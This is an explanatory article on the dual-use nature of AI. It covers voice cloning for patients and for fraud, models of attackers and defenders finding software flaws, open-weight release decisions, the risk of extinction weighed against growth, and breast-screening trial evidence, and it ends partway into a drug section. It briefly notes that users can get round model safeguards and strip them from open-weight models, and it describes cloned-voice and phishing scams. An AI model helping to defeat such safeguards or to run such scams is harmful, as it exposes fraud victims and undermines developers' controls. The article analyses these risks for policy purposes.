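# AI that helps with large problems and creates new harms: the evidence on medicine, climate, impersonation and cyberattacks

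## How the same advances in AI can help and harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that people usually think require intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or finding a mistake in a program. Most AI today uses machine learning, in which engineers gradually adjust a large mathematical model until its output fits a set of examples, rather than writing out rules. Doctors use such models to look for cancer in scans, and forecasters use them to predict the paths of storms. Criminals use them to write deceptive messages, imitate voices and break into other people's computers.

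The total benefits and harms of AI are hard to compare, partly because nobody measures them in the same way and partly because some of them are linked. A society can sometimes keep a benefit without the harm linked to it, depending on what the two have in common.

### Dual use and general-purpose AI

A tool or a finding is *dual use* if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink's *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research office of Congress, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Arms-control and export-control officials still use it for technology with both civilian and military uses. Other writers have extended it to anything made for a good purpose that someone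 can use for a bad one, such as hacking or political manipulation.

The wide sense of "dual use" covers AI in both medicine and crime, but it also covers nearly everything else. Boulanin and colleagues concede that people can use machetes and cars for violence, and note that the terrorist group ISIS favoured Toyota pick-up trucks. They think AI still deserves separate attention because it lets people do sophisticated harm without the skill this once required, lets them do much more of it, and may create new kinds of harm. These are claims about amounts, and calling a tool dual use doesn't show whether they are true.

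The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term *general-purpose AI* for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the report with guidance from over 100 experts. Older models mostly did one job, such as labelling a picture "weapon" or "non-weapon". *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) lists some of the things newer models can do: hold a conversation, translate, turn text into speech, analyse medical images, write a program from a loose description, find flaws in software and prove new theorems.

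Models gained many of these abilities as they became more competent in general, without developers training for each one. Rescorla expects existing models to manage many more tasks once someone gives them the technical means and instructions. So a company that builds a better programming assistant is likely to also build a better finder of security flaws, even if it doesn't intend to.

### What a benefit and a harm can share

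In computer security, a *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone do what they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. An *exploit* is a working way to take advantage of that flaw. A *patch* is a software change that repairs the flaw, but it protects only the people who install it.

Two other defences come up constantly. A *firewall* is a filter between a computer or network and the outside world, which lets some traffic through and blocks the rest according to set rules. *Encryption* scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, which keeps a bank payment private even if a stranger intercepts it. (Encryption is dual use in its own right. Some extortionists encrypt a victim's files and then charge for the key.)

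Suppose an AI system finds a vulnerability in the software that hospitals use for patient records. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw to write a patch, and an intruder needs the same knowledge to write an exploit. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that AI agents that detect "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet been able to repair) benefit society when responsible defenders control them and endanger it when malicious actors do. No one can ensure that only well-meaning people are able to learn of a flaw, so the benefit always comes with the possibility of harm. But people can sometimes prevent the harm by influencing the order of events, especially who learns of the flaw first and how quickly the patch reaches users.

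Benefits and harms are less closely tied when they share only a model. A general-purpose model might help a biologist design a protein and also help a swindler write a phishing message, which tricks someone into handing over money, passwords or access. The two uses are unrelated, so the developer could in principle allow the first and refuse the second, and developers do try to.

A model has to recognise a bad request to refuse it, and a phishing message can look much like an ordinary email from a bank. Bengio's team found that safeguards have become harder to get around, but that users still sometimes manage it. They add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and that developers cannot recall these models. Rescorla thinks that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical and that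 governments would do better to work on the consequences.

Some helpful and harmful uses of AI are more alike than protein research and phishing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset, and the same ability may lower the barriers to a harmful experiment. A developer who blocks the harmful request in such a case will probably block some honest ones too.

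Some benefits and harms of AI have only **the progress of a research field** in common. A specialised weather model turns measurements of the atmosphere into a forecast and cannot clone a voice. Its developers may have borrowed ideas, chips and training methods from the developers of speech models, but a legislature could ban voice cloning without losing any forecasts. The public therefore doesn't have to put up with AI scams to get better storm warnings. Those warnings would be a reason not to halt AI research altogether, though, because a better training method helps every kind of model.

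The connection between a benefit and a harm can become closer. A program built to read medical scans has only its research field in common with phishing. If a hospital replaces that program with a general-purpose model, it relies on a model that can also write phishing messages. Rescorla's list suggests that many uses are moving toward general-purpose models.

### Synthetic speech

In speech technology, the same model can both help and harm. A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. The software uses a recording of the voice to produce speech that the person never said. Older systems could not imitate a particular voice. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who lost his voice in 1985, used a synthesizer that sounded like a robot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, recalled his example when it announced a contest to find defences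 against cloned voices, with entries opening in January 2024.

People who know they will lose their speech have the most to gain. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease, destroys the nerve cells that control movement, including movement of the tongue and throat. Patients can record themselves while they still speak clearly, so that a communication device can later use their own voice. Clinicians call this voice banking. The review *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (dysarthria is slurred or weak speech) reports that AI has made the resulting voices more expressive and more like the speaker's own.

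The Australian film director Ian Barry made a synthetic copy of his voice after illness had already slowed and blurred his speech. In *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), written with his speech pathologist, he describes a first program that needed recordings of 50 set phrases and reproduced his impaired speech. A newer program used a short recording from before his illness to recreate his voice at about forty. In May 2025 he used that voice to deliver an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry, and he noticed that the minister listened without interrupting.

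One man's account cannot show how many patients would feel the same. *The tongue may not move, but the voice will* (Dange, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to answering that question. At a cancer hospital in Bengaluru, the team recorded 34 patients before surgery to remove much or all of the tongue. Each recording usually took less than a minute, while older methods of voice banking typically needed several hours. Eight recordings were too poor to use. The team cloned the other 26 voices, and three speaker-recognition programs rated each clone nearly as similar to the patient's recording as two parts of that recording were to each other.

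Patients then rated the clones on a questionnaire, giving an average of 4.5 out of 5 for whether the voice was recognisably theirs but only about 2.5 for whether they felt comfortable hearing it. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the clones helped anyone communicate after surgery, so it shows little more than that hospitals can make such voices and that patients recognise them.

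One item on the questionnaire asked whether someone who heard the clone over the telephone would take it for the patient. A high score means the clone works well for the clinic, but it also makes the clone more useful to an impostor. Dange and colleagues write that high fidelity from a short recording, which makes cloning attractive to clinicians, is a misuse risk if the recording or the clone leaks. The FTC describes the family emergency scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress, and a version aimed at companies, in which the caller uses an executive's cloned voice to request a payment.

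Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who can move almost no part of his body, speaks through a brain implant (Cassella, 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*). One component of the system turns the brain signals of attempted speech into words on a screen. Another reads the words aloud in a voice built from recordings made before his illness. Only the second component uses technology that is also used for impersonation. Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced close to two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute (Ya Libnan, 2026, *AI helped a man with ALS speak nearly two million words*).

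A phone scammer could use the cloned voice but not the brain-signal decoder. If the law banned voice cloning, Harrell could still talk through the decoder, but in a voice like Stephen Hawking's instead of his own. More recent work aims to decode more than words. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a trained singer with ALS whose implant let her sing a musical scale, though outside experts still want real-time tests and devices that sit fully inside the body.

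Barry thinks the choice is easy. He argues that people do not withhold good inventions for fear of misuse, and that "hypothetical risks" are no reason to deny patients their voices. By 2025 the risks were no longer hypothetical, because criminals were already using AI-generated content for fraud. His main argument still holds, because a ban would most hurt people with few alternatives and because there are measures short of a ban. For example, a company that sells voice cloning can check that the speaker has agreed.

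But the Bengaluru team ran freely available software on the hospital's own computer, so no patient's voice left the building. That is good for privacy, but it also means no company was involved to ask about consent, and none would be if a criminal did the same.

### How the concern arose

In February 2017, before the tools that now cause concern existed, a group of researchers met in Oxford to discuss how people might abuse AI, and a year later 26 of them published the result. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) called AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is" and doubted that researchers could avoid making things that others might misuse. They reasoned from the properties of AI systems, which can do a task more cheaply than a person, can be copied to do it many times over, sometimes do it better than any person, and let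 the user stay anonymous and at a distance from the victim.

Brundage and colleagues therefore expected three changes if defences did not keep up: existing threats would grow, new ones would appear, and the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Phishing was their main example of a growing threat. A message tailored to one victim works better than a generic one, but tailoring takes skilled labour, so criminals had to choose between tailoring their messages and sending many of them. If a machine does the research and writing, they can do both, even in languages they don't speak. Voice imitation was an example of a new threat, since most people cannot mimic a stranger convincingly. The group saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real recordings.

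That forecast about voices has held up well. Within six years, the FTC was describing voice clones as hard to detect by ear. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, an AI-generated recording spread online in which a candidate appeared to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, and Boulanin and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the recording changed the result.

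The 2018 group forecast threats but did not measure any, and they explicitly left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take dual use seriously and borrow good practice from computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. In 2022, drug-discovery researchers warned that someone could misuse their AI software to look for poisons. This had never occurred to them before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

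### Which evidence answers which question

In 2026, Bengio's team reported growing real-world evidence for several of these risks, including that criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Good data on how common or costly AI-made scams are remained scarce. The team describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Being clear about what each piece of evidence can show is part of the solution.

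Theory can identify the conditions under which a powerful tool would do more good than harm, but checking whether they hold requires data. In medicine, randomised trials provide some of that data. Researchers randomly assign patients to receive AI-assisted care or not, so a difference in outcomes is hard to attribute to anything else, at least in the hospitals that took part. Weather forecasts are even easier to judge because they can be compared with the weather that follows.

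Fraud has no comparable independent check. An experiment can establish whether volunteers mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker, but volunteers who expect a trick are in a different position from a grandparent who has just been told of an accident. Complaint records and incident reports cover real victims, but they miss people who never noticed the fraud or never complained, and victims often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Tests of AI in computer security show what a model can do against a chosen target. Bengio's team caution that test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice.

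When a developer limits or withholds a model, records can show what it feared and how it responded, but not what would have happened if it had released the model without restrictions. Surveys can establish what experts and the public believe and would accept, which matters for policy even when the beliefs are mistaken. Laws show which trade-offs a government was willing to make binding, but finding out whether they changed anything usually takes years of enforcement.

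## Theory: when a powerful tool does more good than harm

The usual way to judge a powerful tool is to estimate its benefits, subtract the harm it may do and compare the result with the alternatives. When a harm is uncertain, economists multiply its size by its probability and call the product the *expected harm*. Theorists of dual-use AI disagree mostly about the inputs to this calculation, such as whether attackers would have got the tool anyway and how much weight to give irreversible losses.

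### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a company has built a model that speeds up medical research but could also help criminals break into computers. All the numbers here are invented. If the company waits six months to make the model safe, the public forgoes 60 units of benefit. If it releases the weights now, there is a 2% chance of a loss of 2,500 units, an expected harm of 50. It could also choose *restricted access*, giving the model only to vetted users. Say this keeps 70% of the benefit and a quarter of the expected harm.

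| Choice | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result | Net result if the possible loss is 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release now | 60 | 50 | 10 | −20 |
| Restricted access now | 42 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 22 |
| Waiting six months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of a disaster is 2%, open release is better than waiting at a possible loss of 2,500, equal at 3,000, and worse at 4,000. The two choices are also equal if the loss stays at 2,500 and the probability rises to 2.4%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster that precisely, so this calculation is unlikely to settle a disagreement over whether to release the weights or wait.

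Restricted access does better than both open release and waiting, and would do so for any expected harm from open release between 24 and 168 units. But that depends on good vetting. If vetting halved both the benefit and the harm, restricted access would net only 5 units, less than open release. The zero for waiting also depends on the assumption that six months of work removes the danger. If the company released the same unsafe model half a year later, the public would lose 60 units and gain no safety.

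### When attackers and defenders both get better tools

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. The idea comes from the study of war, where most writers treated the balance as a fixed feature of an era's technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes as both sides invest more. Their question matters for AI because a better tool for finding software flaws has an effect similar to increased investment by everyone who has it.

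In their model, a piece of software contains N flaws. An attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, and a defender makes enough effort to find D. The attacker profits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable zero-days is

A × (N − D) / N

until one side has found everything. Take software with 10 flaws and two sides that always make equal efforts. If each finds one flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two will rarely find the same one. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. At eight each the number falls to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. More investment first helps the attacker and then helps the defender.

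Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Half a wall is worth much less than half as much as a whole one, because an invader can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point can stop nearly all attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every weak point.
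- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and does real damage if it succeeds at any.

Missile attacks on a warship probably fail the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot fill the air around it with them because they would get in each other's way. If the attacker's missiles and the ship's interceptors both double, about twice as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for future work, so their result gives no reason to expect that better AI will eventually defeat scams.

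Even for software, the model makes three simplifying assumptions: the two sides search independently, discoveries rise in proportion to effort, and nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to the first two. If automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better. The third is more of a problem because programmers write new flaws all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

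The model also assumes that defenders invest at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) accepts this for leading technology companies but not for the many organisations that lag behind them. A small hospital that buys no new defences does not reach the favourable part of the curve, even if a large software company does.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a different model, in which even a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by spending more, because part of the attacker's return grows with the defender's own investment in AI. The models differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender uses up a finite stock of flaws, while this one builds defences that an attacker can wear down. Both situations exist in computer security, and theory alone cannot establish which is more common.

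*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. The balance can refer to the cost of attacking, the damage done or the temptation to strike first, and these can change independently. Whichever side is ahead, the practical aim is still to help defenders. That seems right for security policy. But someone deciding whether to release a particular model still has to guess whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

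### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it. In practice someone has to write a patch and the users have to install it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defender knows of 1,000 flaws and repairs 50 a week, and that attackers get an equally good flaw-finding tool after 12 weeks. The defender has repaired 600 by then and 400 are still open. If the tool had found 3,000 flaws, 2,400 would be open. (Real repair rates come up later, with the case studies.)

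The better tool did no harm by finding 2,000 more flaws, because those flaws were in the software all along and the defender makes 600 repairs either way. If the attackers' tool can also find all 3,000, then 2,400 are open to attack whether or not the defender knew about them. A longer list helps a little, because the defender can repair the most dangerous flaws first, but it does harm if it leaks.

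The example does show that a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to repair flaws. Fixing all 3,000 flaws in 12 weeks would take 250 repairs a week. At the old rate of 50 a week, it would take 60 weeks.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) reaches a related result for intruders who must get past several defences before someone detects them. The chance of at least one breach depends more on the relative speed of attack and defence than on the number of attacks. A small change in relative speed can offset an exponential change in the number of attacks. The paper does not predict which side AI will speed up more, but notes that defenders can deliberately slow some steps, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so they may be unable to use all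 the speed AI offers.

### Publishing research that others could misuse

Computer security researchers have long published flaws so that people can fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether AI researchers can rely on the same reasoning. Publication can help attackers, but it can also help people build protections. Which effect is larger depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether a good defence is possible, and whether defenders can understand the research and put a fix in place.

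Software often does well on these tests, since a company can write one patch and send it to millions of computers. Voice cloning does worse because human hearing can't be updated that way. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and families can agree on a password, but each institution and household has to make the change separately. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI researchers shouldn't assume that openness will reduce misuse just because it often does in software.

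Defence may be even harder in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, limiting the best models to responsible users would not be enough to protect people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage.

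Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only security. It can help assess whether publishing a voice-cloning method would increase fraud, but not whether the benefit to people about to lose their speech would justify that increase.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. People who warn about a new model often list the harmful things it can do, but such a list is weak evidence of marginal risk if criminals can already do those things with a search engine or an older program.

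Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing how much risk an open model adds. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without the model, describes the existing defences, and looks for evidence that the model adds risk. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though their conclusions could still be correct.

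The team also applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could be adapted to depict a particular person, many ran on an ordinary phone, and there were already victims.

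The first of those answers is out of date. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. The method still works, but the assessment needs to be redone because models have since become far better at finding flaws.

Marginal risk can change the invented release decision a good deal. Suppose half of the 2% chance of disaster would exist anyway because of a rival's model. Then the release adds an expected harm of 25 instead of 50. Open release now nets 35 and restricted access 35.75, which is practically a tie. (The rival's model would presumably supply some of the benefits as well, so a full comparison would reduce both sides.)

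The method can mislead if analysts always compare a new model with the latest release. Ten companies might each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each could truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the ten releases together had added a large one. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other comparisons but do not say which to use. They also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

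### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user, repair a fault for everyone at once or shut the model down. It permanently gives up these powers when it publishes the model's weights.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer can always open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open releases than for closed ones. The argument is more persuasive because it comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. The framework also lists many reasons for openness, including outside scrutiny, privacy, support for neglected languages and defenders' ability to run a model on their own machines.

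Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Regulators can recall most products if they injure people after going on sale, but open weights can't be recalled once released, so evidence of harm may come too late to act on.

Economists have studied the same problem for technology in general. Acemoglu and Lensman showed in 2023 that when a transformative technology has large benefits and large costs, delaying its adoption can be best if the costs are somewhat irreversible. A society may learn about the damage while it waits, and this knowledge is more useful if there is still time to change course.

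The best objection to waiting is that one company's restraint may not keep the choice open. If another developer releases an equivalent model next month, the cautious company has preserved very little, and tests suggest that open-weight models trail closed ones by only months. The case for waiting also depends on people learning something relevant in the meantime, and a company cannot learn much about how criminals would use a model if no one outside can use it.

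### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this objection. A laboratory has a dual-use AI model and must choose among four policies:

- controlled access, in which users reach the model only through its owner
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get it early and the public gets the weights later
- open weights with safeguards, which experts can strip out but casual users may not
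- open weights with minimal restrictions

If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, building their own model or downloading a foreign one. Defenders can look for substitutes too. Commey's illustrative rates of finding one are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (λ_S) and 0.70 a year for defenders (λ_D), which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At these rates, withholding delays defenders more, because they have a 50% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 61% for adversaries.

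It does not follow that release is better, because a third group, opportunistic criminals, has little hope of finding a substitute. Release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Commey calculates the welfare W from each policy as

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b − H(t)] dt − I

where the integral runs from the release decision into the indefinite future. Here b is the flow of ordinary benefits, such as privacy and competition, and H is the flow of harm. H rises with the gap between what sophisticated adversaries and defenders can do, and it also includes opportunistic misuse. I is a one-time loss from not being able to recall the model, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later effects count for less. Other variables cover how many defenders each policy reaches, how useful the model is to each side, how much misuse the safeguards deter and how much they get in the way of honest work.

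The main result, for a simplified version, is a threshold. If adversaries find substitutes slowly, controlled access is better, and above a certain speed open release is better. The threshold is

λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

where θ is controlled access's lead over open release when adversaries never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. If θ is one half and ρ is 0.35, as in Commey's illustration, open release wins when adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. Sometimes there is no threshold. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is bad enough, controlled access wins at every speed, and if the ordinary benefits are large enough, open release does.

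A defender-first window, in which defenders get the model before the public does, protects people only if defenders put the model to use before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely improves those odds.

Commey then calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access came first in only 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range and in 32.3% with a wider one, where it came first almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

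Commey did not estimate the inputs from data and lists six important quantities that no one has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes. The model also uses a steep, fixed discount rate of 0.35 a year, so a harm ten years away counts for about 3% of the same harm today unless the analyst enters it separately as part of the irreversible loss. The model is therefore better for checking arguments than for choosing a policy. For example, a company that says it is withholding an AI model to give defenders time should be able to say which defenders, how soon they will be ready and why attackers won't be ready first.

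### Growth against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a much larger gamble, in which AI makes everyone richer but might cause human extinction. A society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption at a rate g and carries an annual extinction risk δ. It should keep running the AI as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than g/δ. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to them.

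Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. How long society should run it depends on how much people gain from extra wealth once they are rich. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, as many economists assume, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, it should not start under either assumption. Jones says the risk figures are made up.

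Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, the extinction risk is a single gamble at the start. If well-being has a ceiling, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% when AI only brings 10% growth, and 7.1% even when it brings infinite consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%. This is because rich people gain little from more money, while lives saved by medicine are measured in the same units as lives lost in a catastrophe.

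This is a reason to take medical benefits seriously, but not to accept a 29% chance of extinction. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also ends humanity's future. The model also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden's online extension of the model, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and in the corrected version some pause is the best choice in certain cases.

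### What the sums leave out

A technology can do more good than harm in total and still benefit one group at another's expense. Voice cloning, for example, helps patients with ALS and hurts grandparents who send money to an impostor. Adding the two effects together treats the patient's gain as if it made up for the grandparent's loss. The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but usually no one arranges this. Commey notes that a company may release too much if the harm from misuse falls on outsiders, and too little if it profits from keeping control. Jones's model also implies that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people, because they have more to gain from growth, yet a single decision about AI imposes the same gamble on both.

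The probability of a rare loss is hard to estimate from past experience. If each release carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still be a 36% chance of getting through 50 releases without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below 2%, and in the invented example above, the difference between 2% and 2.4% was enough to change the decision. Experts can offer estimates, but a calculation that uses them will be no more reliable than the estimates themselves. It is more useful to work out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision, and then ask whether anyone can rule out a risk that high.

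Given this uncertainty, some people would hold back a model until its developer can show that the risks are under control. Özcan and colleagues take roughly this position on the most capable open-weight models. Critics reply that delay can also cause permanent harm, because patients may die whom an unreleased model could have helped save. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients.

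Both sides point to irreversible losses, so irreversibility alone does not decide between them. Precaution has the stronger case if the possible loss is far larger than the benefit lost by waiting and the developer has a plan to reduce the danger during the delay. It has a weaker case if equivalent models are already available, or if the delay has no end date and no one is using the time to reduce the danger.

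## Medicine: clinical trials and controlled tests

The benefits in the last section's release decision were hypothetical. In medicine, researchers have measured some real ones by comparing patients whose care involved AI with similar patients whose care did not. The best evidence concerns specialised tools, such as those that read breast X-rays. General-purpose models could also help a scammer or a hacker, and researchers have mostly tested their medical uses on written cases, old patient records and molecules in a laboratory.

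### Breast cancer screening

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists (doctors who specialise in reading scans) normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, although very few show cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work without more cancers being missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women were randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

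In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

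| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not catch and that was diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer who got the all-clear.

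The trial's main outcome was interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with about 82 women affected against 93 in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

That was enough to pass, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes no change and a modest increase. The news site ecancer still reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, more accurately calls the fall nonsignificant.

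There is better evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at the screening itself. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With all the women included, the increase was 29%.

Finding more cancers is a benefit only if those cancers would have done harm. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If those figures are right, most of the extra cancers would have surfaced more than two years later, or never. A cancer found years early may be easier to treat. But if it would never have caused symptoms, finding it is overdiagnosis, and the woman is treated unnecessarily.

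The expert panel thinks the benefit is genuine, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but small tumours would also be expected with some overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds could help settle this, because they should find fewer cancers in those women if AI found them early. The trial's main outcome was not deaths, and it would take a longer or larger study to show whether AI-supported reading prevents any.

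Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is close to the 50% that could be saved by replacing two readers with one. Countries short of radiologists would gain a lot. The United States would gain less, because usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram there.

MASAI tested one product in one country, so other programmes may not get the same results. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also reported a higher detection rate when radiologists used AI, by about 18%. It was not randomised, so some of that gap could come from differences between the women or the radiologists.

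The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version MASAI used with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the figure stayed at about 45%.

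These programs only read scans, so all they have in common with fraud and hacking is the progress of a research field.

### When the AI is switched off

If radiologists read 44% fewer scans, they get less practice. MASAI did not test whether this matters, but evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, gives reason for concern. Randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors spot more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform colonoscopies without AI after being exposed to it.

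A study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some of their procedures counted only the procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres had AI, and in 22.4% afterwards.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop. A fall of six percentage points is still large enough to take seriously, because doctors may have to work without AI when a system breaks down or a hospital changes suppliers. A trial that compares doctors with AI to doctors without it would miss this harm, because it would measure the deskilled doctors' performance only while they were using AI.

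### A drug found and designed with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs. About five million people have it, and they live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a statement from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the trial described here. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it.

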